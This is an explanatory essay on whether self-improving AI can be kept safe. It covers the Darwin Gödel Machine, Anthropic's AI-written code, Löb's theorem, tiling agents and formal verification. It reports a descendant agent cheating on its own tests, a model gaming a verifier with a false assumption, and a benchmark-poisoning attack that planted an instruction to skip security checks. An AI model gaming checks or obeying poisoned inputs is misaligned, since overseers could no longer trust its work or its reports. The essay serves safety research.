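# Whether self-improving AI can be made safe against both design errors and deliberate corruption

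## What a self-improving AI is and what making it safe would require

A self-improving AI is a system that changes its own code, weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) or working methods, or that builds or helps build its successors, so that later versions perform better. In 1965, decades before any machine could attempt this, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, and these would design better ones still. Good called this outcome an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

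Most of the safety problem lies in keeping the machine docile. Good's argument gives a reason to expect each version to be more capable than the last, because skill at design feeds back into the next design, but it gives no reason to expect each version to stay docile. A machine that has become slightly less docile may build its successor just as well as before, so whoever runs the self-improvement process has to add something that preserves docility.

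### Three activities under one name

Good pictured a machine already better than people at everything, but what researchers now call self-improvement starts with much less capable systems. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that the field's terms, such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve", don't clearly separate activities that differ enormously in ambition and risk. Safety depends a good deal on what the system changes.

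Scaffolding is the prompts, tools and ordinary code that turn a model into an agent, a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing and acting. An agent can edit its own scaffolding without changing the model's weights. Scaffolding is text, so people can read it, compare it with earlier versions and restore an old one.

A model can also help change its own weights by writing practice problems or grading its own answers. A training run then uses them to update the weights, and the quality of the problems or grades limits how much the model improves. Nobody can read a change to billions of numbers the way a programmer reads edited code, so people mostly have to infer from the new model's behaviour what the training did.

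AI can also do the research that produces the next model, by proposing ideas, running experiments and writing the training code. The older model helps to build a different model rather than modifying itself, but this is still the activity closest to Good's argument. A fault can pass from one generation to the next through the code the older model wrote, the data it prepared or the tests it designed.

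### One turn of the cycle

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into four stages, in which the system diagnoses a limitation, proposes a change, evaluates it and adopts it if it passes.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example, a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffolding. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice, so they use tests instead. Their system begins with a single agent, a language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, a fixed program picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results,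 describes one feature worth adding, and adds it to its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.

Any new agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even with a mediocre score, because a mediocre version sometimes leads to a good one several generations later. The program is more likely to pick agents with high scores as parents, and less likely to pick agents that already have many offspring.

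Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. SWE-bench is now too easy for current models, so the absolute scores are mostly of historical interest, but the source of the gain still matters. The underlying models stayed frozen throughout, so the whole gain came from scaffolding, such as better editing tools and better handling of long inputs.

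The tests measured only coding skill, so a rewrite that weakened a safeguard in the agent's code without changing its test scores would have entered the archive like any other. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) under human oversight, but these precautions were not part of the cycle.

Something further happens when the cycle applies to the improvement process itself. Pu and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that keeps submitting code it has not tested. The agent might add a line to its own prompt telling it to run the tests first, which changes how it works. Or it might alter the rule that picks examples for its next round of training, so that it learns more from corrected mistakes, which changes how it learns. It might also rewrite the procedure that comes up with such rules, replacing a simple adjustment with a search over several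 candidates, and use the new procedure from then on. Only this last change makes the process recursive by their definition. They write it as

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

where h is the system's way of doing its tasks, B the set of choices that govern how it learns, F the feedback on its performance, and U the procedure that revises B. The subscript t counts cycles. U stands on both sides of the equation: the current procedure produces its own replacement.

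A bad line in a prompt spoils the work of the versions that carry it, but a fault in the update procedure U can spoil every later change, including changes to the checks that might have caught it. Evidence that the old U made sound changes does not carry over to a new one, so people have to assess the new U by the updates it produces, which takes several cycles.

The Darwin Gödel Machine falls in between. The agent edits its own code, so getting better at coding also makes it better at editing itself. But it could not change the archive, the rule for picking parents or the benchmark. Chen and colleagues make this their main distinction, separating improvement against a fixed outside standard from improvement that can also rewrite the standard. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the fixed-standard kind, though they add that the most advanced work happens inside companies, where outsiders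 can see only what the companies publish.

### Practice in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the most detailed public figures of any company. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it is probably low, since some of the remaining code was auto-generated rather than written by people. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this multiple almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calculated that even so, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output,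 provided the code is as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree.

People at Anthropic still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, but they no longer read everything closely. Human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now examines proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. Using it also means that one Claude model increasingly checks what another has written.

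It is harder to establish how much all this speeds up the research. The most thorough outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included in the comparison. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's overall interval as roughly 1.3 to 3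 times, against a baseline of March 2024 to October 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning behind these numbers. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's understanding that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described signs that this might come soon.

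Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that a doubling of overall progress would imply a roughly tenfold speedup in researchers' labour, with a good deal of uncertainty. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Progress in capability comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve at about two to three times the old rate to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count about equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four- to nine-fold. Allowing for the easy ideas running out sooner raises the estimate to about tenfold.

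Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR credits too much of the acceleration to AI. A company whose researchers had sped up would have good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments, and counting that extra computing power brings AI's share below half. The objection is reasonable, though it too rests on a model of how labour and computing combine. For safety, the exact share matters less than the fact that AI already writes most of the code at a company that builds that AI's successors, while people set the direction and review a shrinking part of the work.

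### Error and sabotage

Two kinds of fault can enter such a process. A design error is one that the builders introduced or missed without meaning harm. For example, developers often fine-tune a model, training it further on a narrower set of examples. Pu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safety behaviour even though the examples were harmless.

Deliberate corruption is a hidden change that someone makes so that the system serves an attacker or fails its owner. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment of this sort by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that can revise its own improvement procedure. The experimenters poisoned the benchmark by placing chosen tasks in it, and the system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on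 ordinary tasks.

The same instruction could have appeared without an attacker if an honest benchmark had happened to contain many tasks of that type. A person reading the instruction afterwards could not tell whether an attacker had caused it. But the cause of the fault greatly affects how well a defence works.

The causes of accidents do not depend on where the checks are, whereas an attacker can plan around the checks. Suppose a company's tests and reviews catch 99% of accidental faults. An attacker who has studied them can discard every plan they would catch and choose one they would miss, so the 99% figure does not measure the attacker's chance of success. Three independent checks that each miss one accidental fault in ten will together miss only one in a thousand, but an attacker can look for a single change that passes all three. Real attackers have limited money, access and knowledge,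 so they may never find a gap that exists.

Accidents in a self-improving system are also not purely random. The cycle generates many variants and favours those that score well, so variants that exploit a weakness in the test have an advantage over variants that don't. Selection can therefore find the weakness much as an attacker would, without anybody intending it. One descendant of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, cheated on its own tests.

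### Foolproof, or safe enough

People who ask whether a self-improving AI can be safe often mean different things by "safe". A foolproof system cannot fail, whatever its input, however many versions follow and whoever tries to make it fail. A system with an acceptably small chance of failure is one for which somebody has estimated that chance and somebody with the authority to accept it has done so. Bridges and aircraft meet only this weaker standard. People who want a proof before any rewrite are asking for something close to foolproof, usually because a serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. Those who would test and correct each version rely on noticing failures in time and ask only for a small enough chance of failure, so an argument that foolproof safety is impossible does not refute their position.

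Even the weaker standard is hard to meet when a system rewrites itself many times. The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 rewrites in one run. If each of 80 rewrites had an independent 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. With a 0.1% chance per rewrite, it would be about 8%. Keeping it below 1% for the whole run would require a rate of about one in 8,000 per rewrite, which is far too low for a few hundred test tasks to confirm. These figures show only the scale of the problem, because actual rewrites are not independent and a later one may repair an earlier fault.

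It is unclear what a probability of failure would measure when the corruption is deliberate. Engineers can estimate how often a part fails by watching many such parts, but an attacker who learns the failure rate will change tactics. Security engineers usually ask what an attacker with a given budget and level of access would have to do to succeed. Protection that is acceptable against a criminal gang may be unacceptable against a state, or against an employee who already has the passwords.

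## The view that safety must be proved before a system may rewrite itself

The first argument for proof concerns accidental faults, and applies the earlier calculation for 80 rewrites to much longer runs. If each of n modifications fails independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, which would be respectable for ordinary software, the chance that 1,000 modifications all succeed is only 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For that chance to reach 99%, p has to be about 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 modifications.

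Testing cannot practically establish a failure rate that low. After m independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/m. Each modification would therefore need some 300,000 trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the conditions the new version will meet. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example of a design that depended on its test conditions. An evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The design passed the test but would have been useless in a room without computers.

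The calculation also treats any failure as final, which would be too pessimistic if people could notice a bad version and restore the old one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason not to count on this in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), an early attempt to design an AI whose goals stay benevolent as it improves itself. He tells designers to assume, conservatively, that nobody can constrain such an AI by force. He also rules out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because self-improvement would eventually remove both. Safety then has to come from the design of the goals themselves. His ideal is a program that its designers know to be reliable, for reasons they could easily explain to a non-programmer. He wants designers to consider this ideal before making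 compromises, but does not expect real programmers to stop worrying.

The total risk does not have to approach certainty, though. Suppose p is 1% for the first modification and halves with each one after that. The total is then at most 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% and so on, which stays under 2% however long the run. The individual risks must shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If they were 1%, then a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, and so on, the sum would grow without limit and a failure would be certain in the end, although its probability would still be only about 13% after a million modifications.

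Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) point out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* that a proof is as strong as its axioms. Each proved modification therefore adds no separate risk. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, the thousandth proved modification is as safe as the first. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms misdescribe the system, the risk for the whole run is roughly 1%, whether it has ten modifications or ten million. The designers take this risk once, at the start, when they have time to examine the axioms.

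Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ask for proof only for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. They think proof is feasible for these changes because early self-modification takes place inside a computer chip, which behaves far more predictably than the outside world. They deny that they are seeking absolute safety.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

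Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that never rewrites itself without a proof. The name honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a program that searches for proofs. Its initial code also contains axioms that describe how the hardware moves from one step to the next, what the designers know about the environment, and what the initial software is. The axioms also define a utility function u, which scores how well things go, for example by the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. Because the axioms describe the machine's own code, it can prove things about that code, including the proof searcher.

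The searcher runs many small programs that build proofs. They can extend a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, for example to add an axiom or apply a rule of inference, and none of these instructions can add a line that does not follow. Along the way a small program can also write a candidate rewrite. The machine then checks whether the last line of the proof has the form

u(switch to the rewrite at time t₁) > u(keep the current software at time t₁)

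If it does, and time t₁ has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the value of keeping the current software and continuing to search, so it already includes any better rewrite the search would find later. A proof of the inequality therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, and Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal. The left-hand side likewise includes the later rewrites the new version would make. The machine needs no separate proof about improvements to its method of self-improvement, because a proof that one change is good must account for every later change that follows from it.

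Requiring proof rules out some good rewrites and makes the search for the rest slow. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements that cannot be proved within it, so the machine has to pass over good rewrites whose value it cannot prove. In practice the length of the search is a bigger problem. The searcher gives each small program a share of the running time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 10⁻²⁰, and the search may take around 10²⁰ times as long as running that program directly. Schmidhuber counts this as a constant factor because it does not grow with the difficulty of the task. He notes that the machine could speed up its own searcher once it had proved that doing so would help, though it would have to find that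 first proof with the slow searcher.

The theorem also guarantees improvement only as measured by the utility function u. If designers fail to specify something that people care about in u, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to a contradiction. People can assume this from outside the machine. But a machine deciding whether to build a successor that uses the same axioms needs to make a similar assumption within its own reasoning, and a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 limits its ability to do so.

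Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that follows the same rule, also using T. The agent cannot complete the natural argument for approving the successor, because it cannot prove in T that whatever T proves is true. The argument needs that step to get from the premise that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe to the conclusion that everything the successor does will be safe.

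□φ means "T proves φ", where φ is the statement that a particular action is safe. To rely on the successor's proofs, the agent has to show in T that □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement itself.

The derivation starts with a sentence ψ, supplied by Gödel's method, that is equivalent within T to "if T proves ψ, then φ". Suppose that T proves ψ. Then T proves □ψ → φ. It also proves □ψ, because it can verify that the proof exists, so it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives □ψ → □φ. Combining that with the assumption □φ → φ gives □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so T has now proved ψ. T therefore proves □ψ, and so proves φ.

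If T could prove □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones. So a consistent system cannot contain a general principle that its own proofs are sound. Before building a successor, the agent must therefore prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe.

Soares and Fallenstein explain that an agent can't approve a smarter successor by working out in advance what it would do in every situation, because a successor that predictable would be no smarter than the agent. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds greater than their own. They suggest that existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that an artificial general running a war would be a different problem because it would have far more freedom to come up with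 strategies nobody expected. An agent has to approve a smarter successor on abstract grounds, based on how it reasons and what it aims at.

The obstacle applies when a system has to approve a successor that will make new decisions by new proofs. A system can still approve some rewrites, such as a faster subroutine that it can prove gives the same outputs as the old one. People can also still trust T.

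One way around this problem is to give each agent a stronger logical system than its successor. Adding to T the principle that everything T proves is true gives a stronger system, T₁. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T. Repeating this step 100 times gives T₁₀₀, which can approve T₉₉, which can approve T₉₈, and so on. Each generation might be faster and better informed than the last, but it would reason with a weaker logic. After 100 handovers, the agent would use T and could not approve another successor this way.

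### What the work on tiling agents achieved

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve similar successors with the same goals, without running down in this way. They call them tiling agents because the design repeats through time like tiles across a floor. They show that agents that reason by logical proof can avoid the Löbian obstacle, at least by technical devices. They extend the result to deterministic but partly unknown environments, and give what they call in the abstract "a very crude extension" to environments that involve chance.

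Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left two problems almost untouched. The first concerns probability. New evidence can lower a probability but cannot undo a proof, so a parent agent's judgement that its successor's choices are good may not survive what the successor learns. The second concerns limited computing power. A real agent cannot find the best possible action, but "good enough" is too weak a standard for approving successors, and they consider Schmidhuber's criterion for switching underspecified.

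Two years later Fallenstein and Soares reviewed this line of work in the report *Vingean Reflection*. In its abstract, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that the usual model of a rational agent, expected utility maximisation, does not respect the Vingean principle. They concede that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, but defend proof as the best formal model then available for how one agent can reason abstractly about another.

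A commenter on the 2013 draft made the more basic objection that there are so many conceivable AI designs that work on any one of them will probably turn out to be irrelevant. The commenter also did not see why agents that search for proofs were a better model of self-improvement than, say, the Chinese economy. The reply was that research on a hard question has to begin with some exact version of it, and that an exact version at least shows people what they cannot yet do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff compare this to chess. They argue that knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is far from enough to build Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, but that someone who did not know even that would have no hope of building it.

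Events so far support the commenter's view. The systems that now write most of a leading company's code are neural networks, and nobody designed them to prove that their successors would be safe. The chess argument still has some force against anyone who claims to know that a self-modifying system will keep its goals, because the theory of when this happens is incomplete even for idealised agents.

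Theorists have since moved closer to modelling agents that reason with probabilities. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), however, starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. It defines one stage of an agent as trusting a later stage if, given the chance, the earlier stage would not prefer to modify the later one. The agents in the paper follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

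For one version of that theory, Demski and colleagues prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks. The proof is easy because this agent chooses its whole plan of behaviour in a single calculation at the outset. It never has to trust a later decision, so the result has little bearing on smarter successors. For a version that decides case by case, they must also assume that whenever some overall plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in it looks at least as good too. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. They describe their results as sketches, and write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can provide significant practical guidance.

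### When an agent has no reason to change its goals

Even a system that reasons flawlessly about its successors might replace a hard goal with an easy one. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that most intelligent systems would avoid this. A future version with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones, so an agent that judges the future by its present goals has a reason to protect them. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved a small theorem to this effect for an agent that modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proved a stronger version and showed when the argument fails.

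In their model each action does two things. It affects the world, and it sets the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A realistic agent, in their terminology, gives an action a taken after history h the value

Q(h, a) = E[u(h, a, e) + γV(π′; h, a, e)]

Here e is what the agent observes next, and E is an average over the possibilities. V is the value of everything that follows, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. It matters that u is the utility function the agent has now and that π′ is the policy that will actually be in force after the action.

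Everitt and colleagues use the example of an agent that plays chess for rewards and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.5 per step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A hedonistic agent, as they call it, scores each future with the utility function it will have by then. It values using the bug at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it uses the bug. A realistic agent scores futures with its present utility function and takes into account that its altered successor would have no reason to play well. If careless play earns 0.1 per step, using the bug is worth only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the agent doesn't use it.

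An agent can also go wrong without any such temptation. If it evaluates its actions as though its current policy will make all its future choices whatever happens, modifying itself appears to make no difference, and it may ruin its own code by accident. Everitt and colleagues call such an agent ignorant.

Their main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its actions at every later step will be exactly as good, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step. If a new policy would act worse after some possible observation, installing it would have a lower value than keeping the original, so an optimal agent would not install it. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to code that runs faster and behaves in essentially the same way.

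The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions, and Everitt and colleagues describe the good performance of realistic agents as "nearly tautological". The agent has to find optimal actions, which no real computer can do in a complicated world. It also has to know which of its actions modify it and how, and they list relaxing this assumption as an important next step. Its modifications must not affect what it observes. The theorem also covers only the agent's utility function and policy, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who has won.

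The result is useful to people only if the original goal is right. If the designers specify the goal wrongly and later try to correct it, the agent will resist, and it would protect a goal planted by an attacker just as well. An agent meant to learn its goals over time may turn itself into one that no longer learns. The theorem supports the demand for proof because it gives a reason to expect that an ideal agent will keep its goals, which means the designers have to get them right before it starts.

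### Proofs about real software

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a framework that requires less of the AI. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a certainty. If every successor had to pass the same outside verifier, no version would need to prove that its own reasoning was sound, so the Löbian obstacle would not arise in its original form. People would instead have to trust the verifier, the world model and the specification, and the last two may be the hardest parts to write.

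*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, November 2026) describes a project at the German security company secunet in which AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote proof-checking programs and proved them correct. Tobias Philipp decided what to build, and people reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs.

The project addresses a weakness in existing tools such as Verus, which verifies programs written in Rust. Verus translates the claim that a program meets its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a solver called z3. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, Verus accepts the program. When a formula is satisfiable, the solver can give an example that anyone can check, but a bare "unsatisfiable" gives people nothing to inspect. Researchers have found dozens of bugs in z3 that could make that answer wrong. Training that rewards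 a model for passing the verifier also rewards it for finding such flaws. Philipp cites an earlier system whose model learned to insert the assumption that false is true, from which anything can be proved.

The remedy is to make the solver output a certificate, a list of steps that a much simpler program can check. For example, these four conditions on two true-or-false variables cannot all hold: x or y; x or not y; not x or y; not x or not y. If x were false, the first condition would make y true and the second would fail, so x must be true. But then the third condition makes y true, and the fourth fails. A certificate records these two steps and the conditions each one uses. The checker follows the steps without searching, so it can be small enough to verify.

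For each kind of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification, a checker and a proof of the checker's soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant whose small core program checks every theorem. For most kinds, they then wrote a second, faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus.

| What the program checks | What acceptance proves |
|---|---|
| Formulas of true-or-false variables | No assignment of values makes the formula true |
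| Formulas with integers, real numbers and data structures | The stated conditions cannot all hold together |
| Formulas about fixed-width and floating-point computer arithmetic | The same, for one standard way of rounding |
| Answer-set programs (sets of rules used in planning and security analysis) | Depending on the verdict, the program has no solution, the reported solution is genuine, or no other solution is better |
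| The last step of Verus's translation into formulas | If the resulting formula is unsatisfiable, no run of the translated program reaches a failing assertion |

All of these theorems establish only that a claim is true if the checker accepts its certificate. The checker may still reject a correct certificate.

The fast checkers had themselves been verified with Verus, which relies on z3. Philipp therefore collected all 3,726 formulas that Verus had sent to z3 for 20 Rust packages, including the three fast checkers, and ran certificates for them through the new checkers. All of them passed, in about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as the verification itself took. Nobody needs to trust z3's answers for those 20 packages any longer. The agents also found soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers.

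These theorems cover programs with exact specifications, not neural networks, and nobody has a comparable specification for the behaviour of a large language model. But much of a self-improving system is ordinary code, such as the scaffolding, the training scripts and the programs that decide which new version to keep. For that code, the project answers the old complaint that proof takes too much human labour. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and verified Rust, and people had about 5,000 lines of specification to review. A proof also works the same way whether a fault is accidental or deliberate. An attacker can search for a change that passes a test suite, but if a theorem covers every input, a search within its terms finds nothing. This is probably the strongest argument for proof today, but it depends on what the theorem doesn't cover.

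That remainder is the trusted base, the parts that must be correct and honest for the safety argument to hold. Philipp lists the core of Isabelle, several compilers, the earlier stages of Verus's translation, the programs that read input files, the code that prints the verdict, and the specifications. Philipp knows of three bugs in the early stages of Verus that let it accept false claims. None affects the project's own guarantee, because a checker that does not depend on Verus also accepts every certificate that counts. The analysis leaves out attacks on the hardware, the operating system and the machine that builds the software. Nobody read the input-reading programs, and the agents wrote only one for computer arithmetic. An independent review introduced 18 deliberate faults into that program. The agents' original tests missed 15 of them, including three that could have led the checker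 to accept a false claim.

The project's history shows that a faulty check can look convincing. Four of six independent reviews of the specification for the translation step found faults, although the agents' validator had reported complete success each time. In one case, a reviewing agent built a false proof that passed every check by using a symbol that two trusted programs interpreted differently.

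Philipp also planted known defects in the system to see which would get through. The verified checkers stopped every false certificate, but the ordinary tools around them had six gaps. One tool, for example, stopped agents from changing an approved specification through the file editor but not through the command line. In another case, a change to the code that prints the verdict made a checker report success for a proof it had rejected. Philipp closed these gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

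A flaw in the specification would defeat all of these defences. The theorem for true-or-false formulas guarantees only that any certificate the checker accepts is correct. A checker could satisfy it and still reject valid proofs when it met a hidden trigger, or copy its input to an outsider. Philipp built neither kind of checker, but concludes from the theorem's wording that only a closer review of the specification would catch them.

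## The view that no plan can cover everything

Every proof of safety, including Philipp's, leaves something unproven that people have to trust. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that further work can never eliminate this unproven part, so a foolproof self-improving AI is impossible in principle. This view rests on several arguments that people often conflate, though they establish quite different conclusions.

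### Who checks the checker

In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that a proof deserves only as much trust as its checker. The checker may contain a mistake, so it needs to be checked too, and so does whatever checks it. Having a checker certify itself doesn't help, because a faulty checker could wrongly approve itself. In practice the chain tends to stop at a person, whose reasoning nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking makes a proof more likely to be correct but never certain, and that the same is true of software and AI.

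This is hard to dispute, but it applies to all of mathematics as much as to AI. Yampolskiy even applies it to the paper's own argument, which "is certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". So the regress rules out a foolproof system but not one that is safe enough. Yampolskiy accepts this, writing that probabilistic checking should give people "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". That assurance could be hard to get, though, because extra checks help only to the extent that they fail independently. An attacker who controls something they all rely on, such as a compiler, might defeat them all at once.

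Yampolskiy also proposes a trade-off between capability and control, and quotes Gerwin Klein, a specialist in formal verification, in support. Klein argues that nobody can verify the safety of a system that can do truly unexpected things, because nobody knows what it will do. This goes too far, because a chess program can surprise its programmers with every move and they can still prove that it will never make an illegal one. But that proof is possible only because the rules of chess define exactly which moves are legal, and nobody has comparable rules for acting safely in the world.

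### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can always finish and correctly report, for every program, whether it has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which relies on Alan Turing's 1936 discovery that no algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is safe, meaning that it never erases the backups. For any program M and input w, someone could write a new program that simulates M on w, sealed off from the real files, and erases the backups if the simulation stops. The new program is safe exactly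 when M never stops on w, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

The difficulty can arise in a very short program. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) describes one that checks each even number above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. The conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Someone who watches the program long enough will see it open the safe if it ever does, but a million uneventful steps do not prove that the safe will stay shut on the next one.

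Yampolskiy had applied the theorem to self-improvement a decade earlier. One proposed design searches through all possible programs for a better version of itself. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that such a system would have to test arbitrary programs for properties such as high intelligence, and that no test can do this for every program. The same limit applies to safety. Self-modification adds work because a proof covers only one version of the code, and somebody has to redo it after every change. Yampolskiy suspects, though, that re-proving slightly altered code is easier than starting afresh. Yampolskiy also worries about bugs that do not hurt performance, because they are hard to detect and might build up over generations until the system misjudges its own successors.

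Others apply the same reasoning to containment. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider summarises a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary superintelligent program will harm people in an arbitrary state of the world. Haider concludes that people should give up on perfect control and put their resources into managing risk.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, looked at the step in which an automatic gate accepts or rejects a proposed change. They call a gate sound if it never approves a change that is not an improvement, and complete if it never rejects one that is. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0. The candidate q runs a copy of the gate V on the question of whether q should replace p, and then behaves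 as follows:

q outputs 0 if V(p, q) = approve, and outputs 1 if V(p, q) = reject

If the gate approves q, q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that programs can refer to their own code in this way. Every automatic gate that always reaches a verdict therefore misjudges at least one candidate.

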